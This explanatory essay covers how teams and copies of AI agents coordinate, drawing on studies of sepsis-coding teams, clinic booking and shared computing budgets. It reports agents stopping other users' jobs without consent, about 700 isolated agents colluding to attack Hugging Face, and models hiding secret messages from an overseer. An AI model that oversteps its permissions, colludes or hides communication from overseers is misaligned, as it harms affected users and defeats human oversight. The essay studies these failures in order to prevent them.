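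Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents who would act on a problem if they were alone fail to act in a group. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole program and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for the three recorded behaviours.

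This doesn't prove that those behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random. By the same calculation, they accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap in the news task, and that share was not statistically significant. Agents in ordinary teams noticed harm in only about 7 per cent of runs in that task, compared with 27 per cent in the sepsis task.

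The researchers also tried changing how the teams worked. Some teams had a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Some had a safety document, a set of requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to an ordinary team's safety score.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
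|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The combination was the most reliable. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole did not reliably help either. In other tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted help with things like evading sanctions. Claude Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

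Like Cursor's workers, a coder that keeps to its own file relies on every fault having an owner. If every part of a program works but the program still misses half the patients, nobody owns that fault. Naming a safety lead makes one agent responsible for it, so the other coders can still keep to their own files.

The researchers scored the teams against the single agent's choice, which limits what the scores can show. Catching more sepsis cases always meant spending more, so the teams made a different trade-off from the single agent rather than failing at an agreed task. Another limitation is that all five models were Anthropic's.

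### When each agent serves someone else

Copies increasingly meet while working for different people, and then they are not a team in the strict sense. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 simulated scenarios with up to five models. It compared a single coordinating agent that served every user with groups in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. Hammond and colleagues would class many of the resulting failures as conflict, their term for cases where agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some and worse for none.

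The separate agents did worse than the coordinator in every environment. These are results for two of the models, as a percentage of the best possible score.

| Task | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
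| Book urgent patients, with facts scattered over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the budget task, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and their jobs needed more computing than the budget allowed. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever did anything dropped from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every group size.

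Some models erred in the other direction. Agents running the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a run, while agents running Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. But a user whose job was stopped would probably object, so a higher group score doesn't show that the agents behaved acceptably. A model judged whether the agents had consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

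The clinic task comes closest to a safety problem. The calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. Agents often avoided this. When facts were scattered over several calls, Sonnet 5's agents gave an alternative, such as a place on a waiting list or advice on self-care, to 78 per cent of the urgent patients they failed. Opus 5's agents booked 57 per cent of theirs for a later day.

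In 57 per cent of Opus 5's failures with scattered facts, the agent handling the patient had all the relevant facts by its last action and still did not make the booking. Telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on facts it heard from other callers and book before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, and Sonnet 5's from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent.

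### A lower bar for stopping than for acting

One way to balance these dangers is to require less evidence for some acts than for others. A copy could pause the work or report a problem based on its local evidence alone, but would need agreement from others, a different kind of check, or a person's approval before taking an irreversible step.

An invented example shows when the rule is worth following. Suppose 100 copies prepare a software release that has a serious fault 2 per cent of the time, and releasing the fault does damage equal to 1,000 hours of work. If there is a fault, at least one copy spots it 80 per cent of the time. If there isn't, each copy independently raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time.

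Letting any copy pause the release prevents an average of 16 hours of damage per release (0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000), but it also means pausing about 64 per cent of all releases. The rule is worthwhile if each pause takes up less than about 25 hours. If someone can check an alarm in an hour, the rule is clearly worthwhile, even though nearly all the pauses are unnecessary. The same rate of false alarms would be disastrous if each copy could wipe the servers on its own authority.

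But only about one alarm in 40 would be real, and people who receive that many false alarms may stop reading them. The pause could continue while another copy reruns the test that raised the alarm, so that a person sees only the alarms that the rerun confirms. This works best when the check doesn't depend on the second copy's judgement, since that copy may make the same mistake as the first.

A report is also useless if it arrives too late. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tasks, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a special request, sometimes for a safety reason such as needing to eat early because of medication. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, but had it in context when ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent.

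The researchers then reran failed cases with a software check that stopped an agent from placing an order while it had unread messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of reruns with the check and 46 per cent without it. Sonnet 5 did so in 62 per cent with the check and 30 per cent without it. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference. Copies that have a right to report therefore also need a rule that nobody takes the irreversible step before reading the reports.

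The proposal has a deeper problem in the clinic example, where holding back may be impossible to reverse. An urgent patient can lose the chance of treatment because an agent cautiously left the calendar untouched, whereas the clinic can rebook a routine appointment. The rule should favour whichever option keeps more choices open, which may mean acting quickly. If a copy can't tell which option that is, it has a strong reason to ask for help at once.

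Some critics think groups need less conformity. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most others with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether conformity would have made history go better, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their principle.

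In reply, they suggest that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than their failures. They also argue that if other pressures, such as deference to authority, already hold people back too much, the curse may happen to offset them. Whether more conformity helps therefore depends on how reluctant members already are to act alone. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis teams, the coders were too reluctant to deal with problems outside their own part of the job, so telling them to conform more would probably have done harm.

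Allowing any copy to report answers part of this criticism, because a lone copy with a valid warning doesn't have to win a vote before anyone hears it. Under the proposal, a copy could take its evidence to the people responsible for the work but could not decide on its own to publish it, as Ellsberg did when he went to the press. That is a real loss when those people are the problem. The argument for accepting the loss is that a leak can't be undone, and an error that leads one copy to leak may lead every other copy of the model to do the same.

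### Predictable to whom

Good coordination among copies can be dangerous too. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems "collusion", including when the agents share a goal that the people in charge do not. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated worked together through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

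The remedies for miscoordination would not have prevented this. *Institutional AI* argues that collusion in general isn't a failure in the same sense as miscoordination, because it happens when cooperating serves the agents' own aims. Clearer conventions and faster messages could make a colluding group more effective.

Copies of an agent can be predictable to one another without being predictable to the people responsible for them. If the copies agree to stay silent unless a test fails, they can take an hour without messages to mean that no test has failed, but a manager who doesn't know about the agreement can't. Similarly, copies that share a random seed can work out one another's choices, while a person watching may see no pattern.

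Shared background knowledge can even help copies hide information. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model tried to pass secret messages to another inside ordinary text while an equally capable overseer monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time, and success rates rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Copies of one model always share much of their background, so an overseer that runs the same model might be better at spotting such messages, but it might also be easier for the copies to recruit.

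The two kinds of predictability conflict when a copy notices that its team is doing something the people in charge would not accept. Stopping to report it surprises the other copies and may spoil their work, while carrying on keeps the copy predictable to them but leaves the people uninformed. The argument for ignoring local information doesn't apply here because it depends on the team's payoff being the right one, which the copy has reason to doubt. Since the copy can still be wrong, it should report the problem and not sabotage the others' work.

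A developer can reduce the conflict by choosing rules that both copies and people can read. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. Lawfare describes it as a set of high-level values that guide a model's responses without dictating exactly what to do. The values take priority over other instructions, whether from Anthropic or a user. Writing such a document in effect sets one policy for many copies.

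Copies that share broad values can still disagree about particular cases. A narrower rule, such as "if a payment test fails twice, pause the release and tell its owner", lets the copies and the owner know what each copy will do.
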